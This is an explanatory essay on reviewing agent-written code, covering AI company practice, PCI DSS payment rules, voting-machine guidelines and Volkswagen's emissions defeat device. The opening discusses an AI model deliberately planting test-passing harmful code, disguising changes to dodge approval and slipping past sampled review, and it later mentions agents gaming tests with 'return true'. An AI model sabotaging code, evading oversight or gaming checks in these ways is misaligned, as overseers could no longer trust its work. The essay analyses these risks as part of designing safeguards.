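Osmani treats failures as accidents, but an AI company also has to consider whether a model might write harmful code on purpose. A model doing so could choose a flaw that passes the tests and looks routine, so checks that catch ordinary bugs might miss it. Anthropic says the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, and unread code is one way that could happen.

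Anthropic's risk reports, which assess how its models could cause serious harm, cover this kind of sabotage. Broadly, they treat human review as one of several safeguards, alongside automated monitoring of the models' actions and tests of their behavior. The reports don't depend on people catching every harmful change. That seems right, given how many bugs Anthropic's reviewers missed when nobody was trying to hide anything.

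If Claude both writes and reviews a change, the same flaw in the model's aims could affect both steps. Sorting changes by risk is also less useful against sabotage than against accidents, because a model could try to disguise a harmful change as one that needs no approval.

Reading a random sample of changes could catch a model that repeatedly plants harmful code, but would probably miss a single instance. Suppose that a company merges 30,000 changes a day and people read 1% of them. If a model planted something harmful in 30 changes every day, people would have about a 26% chance of reading at least one of them on a given day, and about a 95% chance within ten days. If it planted only one, that change would have a 99% chance of going unread. Sampling also works only if the reader recognises the harm, and the code must be understandable even if people read very little of it.

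### OpenAI's experiment, and 3,100 opinions

In February 2026 Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, described a team that had relied on agents even more heavily. Three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review them but didn't have to, and agents gradually took over almost all the reviewing.

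On the Claude Code team, the risk of a change determines whether a person must approve it, but Lopopolo's team left the choice to each engineer. His team wanted the code to be legible to agents first, and accepted code that didn't suit human taste as long as it was correct and later agents could work with it. People still spent every Friday cleaning up poor code at first, until the team wrote down its standards and had agents do the cleaning regularly. Lopopolo didn't know how well the design of a program written this way would hold up over several years, and five months is too short to tell.

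Programmers elsewhere disagree about whether arrangements like these are wise. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 public documents (1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads). They had language models label the claims in each document from three angles: one neutral, one focused on how agents might erode review, and one focused on how they might strengthen it. The researchers then developed by hand a theory of how factors such as review load, code quality and programmers' understanding affect one another.

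Their central claim is that whether agents make software better or worse depends on code review, specifically how expert the reviewers are and how the team organises their work, rather than on the agents themselves. If so, Anthropic's results may not carry over to a company that buys the same reviewer but has less experienced engineers. However, the theory is based on articles about code review, not measurements of it. Early adopters and companies with something to sell write many of these articles, and language models may have written some of them. The researchers present the theory as something to test.

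Their data from public projects on GitHub also show that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. The Claude Code team's goal also allows this, since the one person involved can be the author. The author knows best what the change is for, but if they misunderstood what customers wanted when they wrote the prompt, they will probably approve code that repeats the misunderstanding, however carefully they read it.

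## Payment card rules: review and a person who answers for it

StrongDM and Anthropic could decide for themselves how much code people had to read. A company that handles card numbers has less freedom, because the card industry has rules for reviewing and approving changes to its software. Under those rules, review and approval are separate jobs, and review is much easier to automate.

The rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. It is meant for every business that stores, processes or transmits card data, or that could affect the security of that data. Card brands such as Visa and the banks that handle shops' card payments decide who must comply, and they enforce the standard through their contracts. The standard is not a law, and if it conflicts with one, the law applies.

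### Review before release

Requirement 6.2.3 of the current version, 4.0.1, covers software that a business writes for its own use or has someone else write to its specifications. The business must review this software before release to find and correct vulnerabilities. The review must check that the code follows secure coding guidelines and look for established and emerging kinds of vulnerability.

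A note to the requirement allows "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so a person doesn't have to do the review. Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds two conditions for manual review only. The reviewer must know about code review and secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone the business has formally made accountable for releases, as long as that person neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

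So a business whose people read the code needs an author, a reviewer and an approver, while one that relies on automated review needs neither an independent reviewer nor management's approval. This difference may be partly an accident of drafting. Cloudaware's *6.3.2 Review custom code prior to release to production or customers* reproduces the older rule, which required both unconditionally. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) describes the split into two requirements as a clarification, so the Council probably didn't intend to relax anything. The guidance printed beside 6.2.3 still mentions management signoff, but guidance is not a requirement, and the wording of 6.2.3 lets a business use automated review alone.

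A language model that reviews a change is an automated process, and nothing in 6.2.3 excludes it. The drafters may have been thinking only of scanners that search for known patterns of unsafe code.

Under requirement 6.5.1, every change to a live system also needs approval, however the business reviewed it. The business must document why it made the change, how the change affects security, and that "authorized parties" approved it. Requirement 6.5.4 separates the roles of developers from those of the people who run the live system, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach customers.

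### The Council's principles for AI

These requirements apply to all changes, including those an agent wrote. Their wording doesn't mention agents, and Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, complains that the standard doesn't address agents that query databases and push commits.

In September 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council published advice on AI, which Jamieson (2025) introduced in *AI Principles*. The Council reasons that AI systems are not people and so cannot accept responsibility. Businesses should therefore not give them jobs that require someone to accept it formally, such as looking after encryption keys or giving management-level approval. AI may create, test and deploy software, but a business should not fully automate the process, and a person should oversee it from end to end. The business should also log what the AI does, including its prompts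 and reasoning if possible, and make one person ultimately responsible.

AI may still provide information for an approval decision and carry out the work once a person has decided. The Council also accepts that businesses will use AI to write and test software, but warns that an AI system that can write software may not have learned to write it securely.

These principles are guidance. Their only "must" is that businesses follow the existing standards when they use AI. A business that ignored the rest would be taking a risk, but it would fail an assessment only if it also broke a PCI DSS requirement.

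### A change to the refund routine

Suppose the shop that sold the 80-dollar lamp handles card numbers on its own servers, so its payment software has to comply. Until now it could refund only whole orders. An engineer asks an agent to allow partial refunds, and the agent writes this:

```python
def refund(order, amount_cents):
    if amount_cents > order.paid_cents:
        raise RefundTooLarge(order.id)
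    payments.refund(order.charge_id, amount_cents)
    log(order.id, "refund", amount_cents)
```

The function compares each refund with what the customer originally paid instead of what remains after earlier refunds. A customer could get 50 dollars back on the lamp and then another 50, unless the payment company refused the second refund. PCI DSS requires developers to guard against attacks on "business logic", which would include a customer exploiting this mistake.

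The change then goes through these steps:

| Step | Must a person act? | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Record the reason for the change and its effect on security (6.5.1) | No, an agent could draft the record | The change record |
| Review the code and correct it (6.2.3) | Only if the shop chooses manual review | The findings and the corrections |
| Test the change, including against common attacks (6.5.1) | No | Test results |
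| Approve the change (6.5.1) | Yes, in practice | The approver's name, the date and proof of their authority |
| Release only reviewed and approved changes (6.5.4) | No, if a program blocks all others | Access settings and a demonstration |
| Have a way to undo the change if it fails (6.5.1) | No | The written procedure |

The assessor reads the shop's written procedures, interviews staff, and picks recent changes to the live system to trace back to their records. Starting from the changes can reveal one that has no records, which an assessor who started from the records would miss.

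The assessor checks that the code review took place and that the shop followed its own process. The testing procedures don't require the assessor to read the refund function and look for bugs. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) lets assessors use AI for tasks such as document review, but the lead assessor has to make the critical judgments.

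If the company uses automated review, the engineer, the approver and the assessor can all do their jobs without reading the code. If it uses manual review, the reviewer has to read the code, but the approver probably doesn't. KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 6.3.2*, an assessment firm's explanation of the older rule, explains that management does not perform the code review but signs off that the developers have made the necessary corrections. The current wording is a little less clear, because it calls for management to review and approve "code changes", where the older rule referred to the results of the review. But the guidance beside it describes management's approval as confirming that a review took place, which makes the review harder to skip.

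Either kind of review could miss the refund mistake. A scanner that looks for unsafe patterns would not flag the comparison. A language model might well notice the mistake, and so might a person, though the guidance warns that code review is tiring and works best in small amounts. The guidance also suggests checking how the program behaves, and a test that requested two refunds for one order would expose the mistake.

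For manual review, the standard doesn't define who the author is when an agent wrote the code. If the agent is the author, the engineer who gave it the task could review the change and a colleague could approve it. If the engineer counts as the author, the shop needs two colleagues, one to review the change and one to approve it. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because an engineer who forgot about repeated refunds when writing the prompt could easily forget about them again when reviewing the code.

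The Claude Code team aims to have at most one person involved in most changes, which would not satisfy the rules for manual review on either reading. This might be acceptable with automated review, but if the same person started and approved a change, an assessor could object that the company had not separated its roles. The standard does allow very small teams to use other safeguards, such as separate accounts for separate roles.

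### The same test without human review

Now suppose the shop takes people out of the process. Agents write the refund change, run it through scenarios like those in StrongDM's factory, and release it if the satisfaction score is high enough.

This would break two rules. Scenarios test what a program does, while 6.2.3 requires a review of the code itself. The shop could fix that fairly easily by adding an automated reviewer. But it would also lack the approval by authorized parties that 6.5.1 requires. The shop could have a program record "approved" whenever the score was high enough, and 6.5.1 doesn't specify that the authorized parties must be human. However, the guidance beside it describes approvers as individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact, and the AI principles advise against management-level approval by AI. Few assessors are likely to accept a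 program as an authorized party.

A person could instead approve a whole class of changes in advance. The Council's example is AI that finds and installs patches. The responsible person might approve each system separately or give "blanket-level approval", depending on the risk. By analogy, a shop could reasonably give blanket approval to wording changes in its refund emails. Blanket approval would be much harder to justify for changes to the amount the refund routine pays out, because the approver would be accepting the effects of changes nobody had proposed yet.

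Businesses that have a full assessment, instead of filling in a self-assessment questionnaire, can also propose their own controls. They have to analyse the risks and show that the controls meet the objective printed under each requirement. The objective for 6.2.3 is that attackers cannot exploit the software through coding vulnerabilities. A business that relied on scenarios would have to show that the scenarios meet this objective, which is much harder than showing that a review took place. The objective for 6.5.1 includes authorizing all changes, so a business might be able to replace code review this way but probably couldn't replace the approver.

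Requirement 6.2.3 doesn't apply to products a business buys ready-made. If the shop bought access-control software from a company like StrongDM, someone at the shop would have to approve installing it, but under 6.2.3 the shop would not have to find out whether anyone had reviewed the product's code. The Council has separate standards for companies that make payment software, but a product that controls employees' access to a database is not obviously payment software.

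These rules may change. The PCI Security Standards Council began work on the next version of PCI DSS in June 2026 by inviting comments on the current one. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the Council asked which requirements need attention because of AI. The note that allows automated review is an obvious candidate, since the standard sets no minimum for how many flaws an automated reviewer should find.

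### Who is responsible if nobody looked?

The February 2026 essay from Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if software like StrongDM's failed. If an agent made a subtle error in an access system, no person saw it and an intruder got in, liability might fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product. The essay argues that existing legal frameworks assume someone has looked at the work.

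It also identifies a problem with disclosure. A company could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and it scored above the company's threshold. The customer could not judge whether that was good enough, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score. The last problem is that sellers still use the disclaimers from when people reviewed every line. A confident seller could offer a warranty based on its scenarios or the accuracy of its service copies, but insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary liability.

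PCI DSS resolves some of this for payment cards. The shop has to satisfy its bank whoever or whatever wrote the refund routine, and it remains responsible for protecting card data even if it outsources its payment systems. An assessor also has a procedure for confirming that automated review took place. But the essay's point about disclosure still holds, because a reviewer that finds 90% of flaws and one that finds 10% could leave records that look equally good.

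The claim about legal frameworks is probably too strong, because the shop would owe a customer any money it had wrongly charged her whether or not anyone had read the code. The essay's standard is the Accountability principle from Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles* (2023). As the essay quotes it, people must be able to trace a system's output to "an appropriate responsible party", with no gap between the system's behavior and the liability of whoever deploys it. The principle isn't law. Stanford Law School's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* (2026) describes the principles as an ongoing research project that relies on published standards because courts are still making the case law. So the essay is more useful for the questions it raises than for predicting what a court would decide.

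### Is the signature a formality?

A named approver goes some way towards meeting the Accountability principle. But the approver can sign off the refund change without reading any of it, and a programmer might reasonably call that signature a formality. It won't reveal the mistake in the comparison. A busy approver may sign anything that passes its tests, and defaultstate, a newsletter on software, describes reviewers who glance at a change and approve it for that reason. Approvers may also lack the expertise to do better. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*, the security company Jscrambler describes a knowledge gap that often exists when the people who approve scripts on payment pages are not experienced security analysts. (Jscrambler has an AI assistant that is supposed to close this gap.)

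The best reply is that the signature is meant to make somebody responsible for the decision to release, and the review is meant to find bugs. Under the older rule, managers were already approving code they had not read. If the shop had the signature but no review, the objection would be right, but the shop would also be breaking requirement 6.2.3.

Still, automated review makes the signature less valuable. A manager who had not read the code could once ask the colleague who had, but now may have only a report from another program. The approval is also meant to prevent fraud, since the standard separates roles so that two people would have to collude to hide a theft. If an engineer had an agent add a secret refund to her own card, an approver who never looked at the code would not notice. The shop would be relying on the automated reviewer to catch the refund, so it should make sure the engineer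 can't change that reviewer's settings.

The signature also has a limited effect on legal liability. It identifies the employee who accepted the risk for the shop, but the shop is answerable to its bank and customers in any case. It may also be unable to pass the loss on to the company that supplied the model. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability*, AI vendors usually disclaim liability for errors, and businesses implicitly accept the risk when they deploy the product.

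The main benefit comes before release, because an approver who will have to explain a bad refund has a good reason to ask for evidence and to refuse the change if the evidence is poor. This works only if the approver has the time and authority to refuse. Someone who has to sign 300 changes in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. Blaming that person would be unfair and would protect hardly anyone. A shop could test its approvals by occasionally submitting a change without a review report and seeing whether the approver notices.

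The approver does need to understand refunds. Someone who has run the shop's customer service for years but can't read Python might ask what happens when a customer requests a second partial refund. That question would expose the mistake, and asking it takes the kind of knowledge of a change's impact that the guidance on 6.5.1 says approvers should have. If nobody asks and the shop loses money, the approver can explain why they accepted the evidence but not why the routine paid too much. Someone would have to read the code to find out, and these requirements don't oblige the shop to keep the code clear enough for a person to follow.

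## Voting machines: a rule that the code must be clear

Unlike the payment card rules, the rules for American voting machines require code to be understandable. The Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) are federal standards for the machines that record and count votes, and guideline 2.3 calls for voting system logic that is "clear, meaningful, and well-structured". Guideline 9.1 takes a different approach by requiring that a software fault can never change a result undetectably, which in practice usually means keeping paper ballots that people can count by hand. If officials can catch a wrong result that way, it isn't obvious why anybody needs to read the code.

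### Who applies the guidelines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, issues the guidelines and adopted the current version, 2.0, in February 2021. The EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) says that following them is voluntary except in states whose own law requires it. But most states use at least part of the guidelines when they approve systems, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) by the manufacturer ES&S, so a company that wants to sell voting machines across the country has little choice but to follow them.

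The company gives its code to an EAC-accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests the system against the guidelines, the EAC decides whether to certify it, and each state then makes its own decision. New York, for example, has an independent expert review the source code. When Texas considered the Verity Vanguard system in September 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Appel read its technical documentation and the laboratory's report, and attended a three-day examination in Austin.

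Verity Vanguard, made by Hart InterCivic, was the first system certified to version 2.0. Slides from the EAC (2026) list only one other certified system and five more under test. Most Americans therefore still vote on machines approved under older versions, and the older rules on code still matter.

### What "clear" means in practice

Version 2.0 puts its software rules under Principle 2, on high-quality implementation. When manufacturers write voting software themselves, they must use a high-level language, meaning one with the usual building blocks such as loops and if-then-else, and follow a published, credible set of coding conventions. Such conventions normally cover names, layout and comments. A 2025 draft of the next version keeps the wording of guideline 2.3.

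The first version was more specific. *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 1* (2005), in a text from May of that year, seven months before adoption, lists rules that the laboratory had to apply if a manufacturer had no suitable conventions of its own. These are a few of them:

| Rule | How it helps a reader |
|---|---|
| No more than half of the modules may exceed 60 lines, and none may exceed 240 without a justification | The reader can take in one piece at a time |
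| Each line has at most one executable statement | Nothing hides at the end of a line |
| Programmers must write `if (flag == TRUE)`, not `if (flag)` | The condition is explicit |
| Every number other than 0 and 1 needs a name or an explanatory comment | The reader knows what the number is for |
| A vote counter needs protection against exceeding its limit, even if no election could be that large | The reader doesn't have to guess how large an election might be |

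The shop's discount function from the first section would fail, because nothing in it explains the numbers 100000, 5 and 100. Most of these rules are easy to check, but a program can satisfy all of them and still count votes wrongly. Readers easily miss mistakes, including one in the document itself. Its example of nested conditions, which looks like C, contains `if (a = true)`. In C, a single equals sign sets `a` to true instead of checking whether it is true, so the condition always holds.

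An advisory committee's proposed rewrite of the 2005 guidelines replaced these built-in rules with published conventions, much as version 2.0 later did. *Chapter 1* of the proposal's testing section explains that reviewers would now focus on practices that directly affect integrity and transparency.

The committee also proposed a rule that went beyond style. Under the EAC's *Chapter 6*, the part of the proposal on general requirements, the logic that records and counts votes "shall be verifiably correct". A system would fail if nobody with full access to its design and source code could show that it counted correctly, even if it had never miscounted a vote. Shavit's "algorithmic objects", which people can test but not easily understand, would probably fail unless someone could prove them correct. The proposal kept testing alongside proofs because a proof can also contain mistakes. The EAC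 never adopted the proposal as written.

### What the laboratory does

Under the 2005 rules, the laboratory first checks that the manufacturer's documents are good enough for a review. It then checks the source code against the design in those documents and against the coding conventions. It must also design and run its own tests, and can't substitute the manufacturer's.

*Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System Test Report* (Santos, 2025) records that the laboratory SLI Compliance spent from May 2024 to April 2025 reviewing and testing Verity Vanguard. The laboratory didn't read all of the system's code. Verity Vanguard runs on Windows 10 and includes dozens of other commercial and open-source components, from a database to printer drivers. The laboratory had to review the code of these components only if Hart had modified them, and otherwise could just confirm that Hart hadn't.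 Even if Hart's own code is clear, it depends on millions of lines that nobody at the laboratory had to read.

Reading the code is useful only if the machines in polling places run that same code. The laboratory therefore compiles the program from the code it reviewed, a step called the "trusted build", and records hashes of the files this produces. Later, if state or local officials agree, the EAC can compare machines in use with the certified version. The EAC's *Scott County, Iowa Fielded System Review Report* (2026) describes one such check. A company that discarded its source code could no longer connect the program on its machines to code that somebody had reviewed.

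### Finding a wrong total without the code

Suppose 10,000 people vote on paper and a scanner reports 5,200 votes for Ames and 4,800 for Baker. Officials draw 150 ballots at random, read each one, and compare it with the scanner's record of that ballot. One ballot is clearly marked for Baker, but the scanner recorded it as a vote for Ames.

One mismatch doesn't show that Baker won, so the officials draw more ballots and find more mismatches. They then count all 10,000 by hand and get 4,900 for Ames and 5,100 for Baker, so Baker takes office without anyone having looked at the program.

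The sample can be small because a fault has to affect many ballots to change the winner. If Baker really won, the scanner must have given Ames at least 201 of Baker's votes. A random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Closer elections need larger samples:

| Reported margin | Fewest switched votes that could hide a Baker win | Ballots to sample for about a 95% chance of finding one |
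|---|---|---|
| 400 votes | 201 | 150 |
| 100 votes | 51 | 570 |
| 20 votes | 11 | 2,400 |

The calculation doesn't depend on whether a programmer made a mistake, an attacker altered the software or an agent wrote it. This matters because, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it is hard to tell just by looking at a voting system's software whether something is wrong with it. Specialists call a system "software independent" if a fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result.

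The method works only if someone takes the sample, keeps the ballots safe, and makes sure that the number of ballots matches the number of voters. If a machine printed the ballot, the paper is good evidence only if the voter checked it and the machine can't alter it afterwards. In 2019 New York ordered an extra review of a Dominion machine after a critic objected that ballots could pass its printer again once voters had checked them, so malicious software could add a vote. The critic could see this problem without finding a fault in the code, because it was in the machine's design.

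### The scanners in Williamson County

Something like the invented example happened in Williamson County, Tennessee, in 2021. Some Dominion scanners printed totals that didn't match the number of ballots shown on their screens. Officials recounted the ballots by hand, and the EAC (2022) says this kept the result accurate.

The recount didn't explain the fault. On 11 January 2022 the EAC opened a formal investigation that included laboratory tests and a visit to the county. On 14 February Dominion gave it further information that allowed the EAC to trace the problem to an error in the scanner's source code. The EAC's *Engineer Change Order (ECO) Analysis Form* describes the repair, which was to reset a "provisional flag" before the scanner processes each ballot. A provisional ballot is one that officials set aside until they have confirmed that the voter was entitled to vote.

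Dominion's code isn't public, but a much simplified version of the fault might look like this:

```c
if (signature_matches == FALSE) {
    provisional = TRUE;
}
if (provisional == TRUE) {
    set_aside(ballot);
} else {
    count(ballot);
}
```

If the scanner can't match the digital signature in a ballot's QR code, it sets `provisional` to true. Nothing sets it back to false, so the scanner also sets aside the good ballots that follow. Adding `provisional = FALSE;` at the top fixes this. This version has short lines, clear names and explicit comparisons, so the style rules wouldn't catch the fault. A test would catch the fault only if it included a mismatch followed by a normal ballot. A reader could catch it by asking what happens to the next ballot, but the scanners had been through certification apparently without anyone asking that.

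The case supports both guidelines. The paper ballots protected the result after testing and review missed the fault. But the recount couldn't show what Dominion needed to change, or whether other counties with the same scanners had the same problem. Someone had to work on the source code to find that out, and clear code makes such work faster.

### What else reading the code can do

A recount happens after the election, when a fault may already have done harm that the recount can't undo. If scanners stop working at noon, some voters will leave the queue and not come back, and their votes will be missing from the paper ballots too. A hand count also can't reveal that a machine secretly stored the order in which people voted, because the totals would still be correct. That record could let someone work out how each person voted. The proposed rewrite noted that inspecting a program's internals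 can uncover functions that tests based on the specification wouldn't cover, and code that secretly records the voting order is an example.

Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, can also find such problems early, and federal law now requires it as well. But a specialist who can read clear code has a better chance of finding a weak point than one who can only probe the machine from outside.

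Public confidence is a weaker reason for code review. The EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual* lists increasing voter confidence among the aims of certification. Yet the results of the source code review of Verity Vanguard are in an attachment marked proprietary, so the public has to trust the laboratory. *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (Levine, 2025) reports that another manufacturer, VotingWorks, is the first to seek federal certification for a system whose code anyone can view. Publishing the code lets independent experts look for faults, and some voters may trust those experts more than a laboratory. But most voters can't read code, and published code doesn't show what a particular machine is running. A hand count that anyone can watch probably does more to convince a losing candidate's supporters.

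### If an agent wrote the code

None of the rules above depends on who wrote the program. A manufacturer could have agents write all its code and, like StrongDM, forbid its own staff to read it. The laboratory would still have to review the code, so the company would need to make the code clear to outsiders. Agents could easily follow rules on line length and comments. The laboratory would find it harder to tell whether a comment gave the real reason for a piece of code, because it couldn't ask a programmer who remembered writing it.

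Di Santi's LLVM programs would probably fail the guidelines, which call for a high-level language with structured loops and conditions. LLVM's intermediate form uses jumps to labels instead. His plan to discard programs and regenerate them would also be impractical. Even the fix to reset one flag in Dominion's scanner went through a formal change order, so replacing a whole program could mean repeating much of the review.

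The 2005 rules contain a possible loophole for generated code. If a commercial package generated source code that went into the voting software, the manufacturer had to give the laboratory that code in human-readable form. But the laboratory only had to scan or sample it for hidden or unauthorised changes, and the limits on module length didn't apply. A coding agent is a commercial product that generates source code, so a manufacturer could argue that its agent's code qualified for the same treatment.

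The laboratory should reject that argument. The same rules require full testing of all software designed for elections, which includes vote-counting code that an agent writes on request. The lighter treatment makes sense for a deterministic generator that many people have used, but an agent might write a particular vote-counting function only once.

The EAC could settle this in a sentence but appears not to have. Version 2.0 predates coding agents, and the 2025 draft doesn't appear to address them. The commission can't adopt new guidelines without commissioners, and President Trump removed the last three in July, dismissing two and allowing the third to resign (Huseman, 2026, *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*). As of October, the staff had kept up much of the agency's core work (Stella, 2026, *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*).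 For now, laboratories will have to apply rules written for human programmers to any agent-written code they receive.

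## Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software deliberately designed to keep pollution low during the official test and let it rise on the road, whereas the fault in the Tennessee scanners was accidental. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm health.

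### How the software detected a test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA for each new type of car, and another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. The emissions test uses a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The main American pattern, called FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the pattern makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also gives manufacturers an exact description of it.

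Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, described how Volkswagen's engine software used that description. When the engine started, the software put the car in test mode if a few temperatures and the air pressure were within limits. The limits were so wide (the coolant could be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C) that almost every trip began this way. The software then looked for reasons to rule a test out. For each known test it stored two curves, which gave the shortest and longest distance the car could have covered at each moment. In much simplified C, the check looked like this:

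```c
for (p = 0; p < 7; p++)
    if (km < lower(p, seconds) || km > upper(p, seconds))
        ruled_out[p] = TRUE;
if (all_true(ruled_out))
    test_mode = FALSE;
```

Suppose one pair of curves allows 6 to 7 kilometres after ten minutes. A car that has covered only 3 kilometres in traffic by then, or 15 on a highway, can't be taking that test. Once the car had gone outside all seven pairs of curves, it left test mode. Some later versions also used the steering wheel, since nobody needs to steer on rollers. Turning it more than 20 degrees for over a second helped to rule out a test.

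Volkswagen could tolerate the detector mistakenly keeping a car in test mode on the road, because the car would only run cleanly for longer than the company wanted. But if the detector switched out of test mode during a test, the car could fail.

Test mode changed how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust it recirculated. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000. Cars with the larger 3.0-litre engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and their software injected less of it on the road, so the tank could be smaller and leave more room in the trunk.

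The cars passed the certification tests because they did meet the emissions limit on the rollers. The instruments were accurate, but they measured the cars only in the conditions that the software was written to detect. Volkswagen gamed the test, as StrongDM's agents did when they wrote `return true`, but in Volkswagen's case people had planned it.

### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team drove three cars fitted with portable instruments on five routes, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. The California Air Resources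 Board (CARB) also tested two of the cars on its rollers. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | Emissions on the road | Emissions on the rollers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

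WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had on the rollers. The team found this difference without seeing the software, by comparing the same car in two settings.

Thompson and colleagues' results also count against several innocent explanations. The team had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. It started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. Car A emitted more while cleaning its soot filter, but the increase was far too small to explain emissions 15 times the limit. Car C met the limit on most routes, so a car could meet it outside a laboratory.

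That still didn't prove that anybody had cheated. Car B stayed below the limit when it cruised on flat highway at 120 kilometres an hour, so hills or changing speeds might have caused the high emissions elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars, and later road tests suggest they were right to be cautious. The University of Michigan reports that the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded limits on the road that they had met in the laboratory. The manufacturers claimed legal exemptions, some of which can be valid, for example when a car climbs a mountain. A gap between laboratory and road emissions needs explaining, but the cause may be poor engineering or a generous reading of the law.

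### From the measurements to an admission

CARB and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for that explanation. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen later agreed to in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, employees gave CARB false reasons, including driving patterns and technical issues, and offered repairs that didn't address the real cause. Then the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to using the software on 3 September, and the EPA made the matter public on 18 September.

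So the regulators learned the cause from a person. Tests had given them reason to keep asking questions and withhold approval, and that was enough to make the company's position impossible to defend.

The EPA and CARB also improved their tests. On 25 September they told manufacturers that they would test cars in new ways, and the EPA said it would now screen for such software. On 2 November CARB announced, in *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*, that recent testing had produced evidence of cheating in the 3.0-litre cars too. Volkswagen denied it that day, but representatives of Audi, which had developed those engines, conceded the point to the EPA on 19 November. This time regulators had test evidence against the company's account within weeks. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious software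 using only vehicle tests.

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can test for it without seeing the code. She could run the official pattern twice, once with the steering wheel straight and once with it turned, and compare the exhaust. But she has to think of the steering wheel first. The software could read dozens of other sensors, and each needs its own experiment.

### Recovering the logic from machine code

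The German supplier Bosch made the engine computers and, as far as Contag and colleagues could tell, wrote all the code on them. Volkswagen adapted the software to each model by filling in numbers, including the points on the curves. The researchers didn't have Bosch's source code, so they worked from firmware images, which are copies of the machine code and numbers installed in a car's computer. They got most of these images from Volkswagen's website for repair shops.

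They also had help from car enthusiasts who modify their engines and trade leaked documents. Some of the documents were Bosch "function sheets", which describe the software in precise diagrams. The diagram of the test detector is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document. Other leaked files matched names to places in the machine code. Where the researchers lacked such a file, they relied on what they had learned from similar computers.

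The sheets call the result of the check the "customer-specific acoustic condition". Someone who trusted that name would take it for a setting to do with engine noise. Its real purpose is clear only from what it compares and what depends on the answer. In a Fiat 500X, by contrast, the researchers found one set of exhaust-cleaning rules labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and another labelled "real driving". The approval rules could apply only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about as long as a standard test. (The researchers call this a defeat device, the legal term for a design that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving without a permitted reason. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged having one when they wrote.)

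To examine hundreds of Volkswagen images, they wrote a program called CurveDiff. It works in four steps:

1. It translates the machine code into a form in which each value has only one origin, so that the program can trace where every number comes from and goes.
2. It finds the standard routine that reads a value off a curve, and lists every place where the software uses it.
3. It looks for two uses that take the same input (the time), read different curves, and compare both results with the same third number (the distance). Together they ask whether the car is between an upper and a lower limit.
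4. It extracts those curves and checks whether any published emissions test would fit between them.

The method doesn't depend on names, so a misleading label can't hide code that detects the test. The researchers ran it on 963 images. It processed 924 within the time limit, typically in under two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of those (44%), spanning eight years and more than a dozen models.

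Only 333 of the 406 had at least one working pair of curves. In the others, someone had entered numbers that no journey could satisfy, which switched the detector off. An inspector therefore had to check the numbers as well as the code to tell whether a car cheated. A laboratory that reviewed only source code, as voting-machine laboratories mainly do, might have seen a general-purpose routine with blank settings.

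The researchers then checked whether the detector made any difference. In 268 firmware images it could affect exhaust recirculation, and in 247 of those the settings meant that it did. The firmware shows which condition changes which part of the engine, which road tests can't establish directly because they measure only the rise in emissions.

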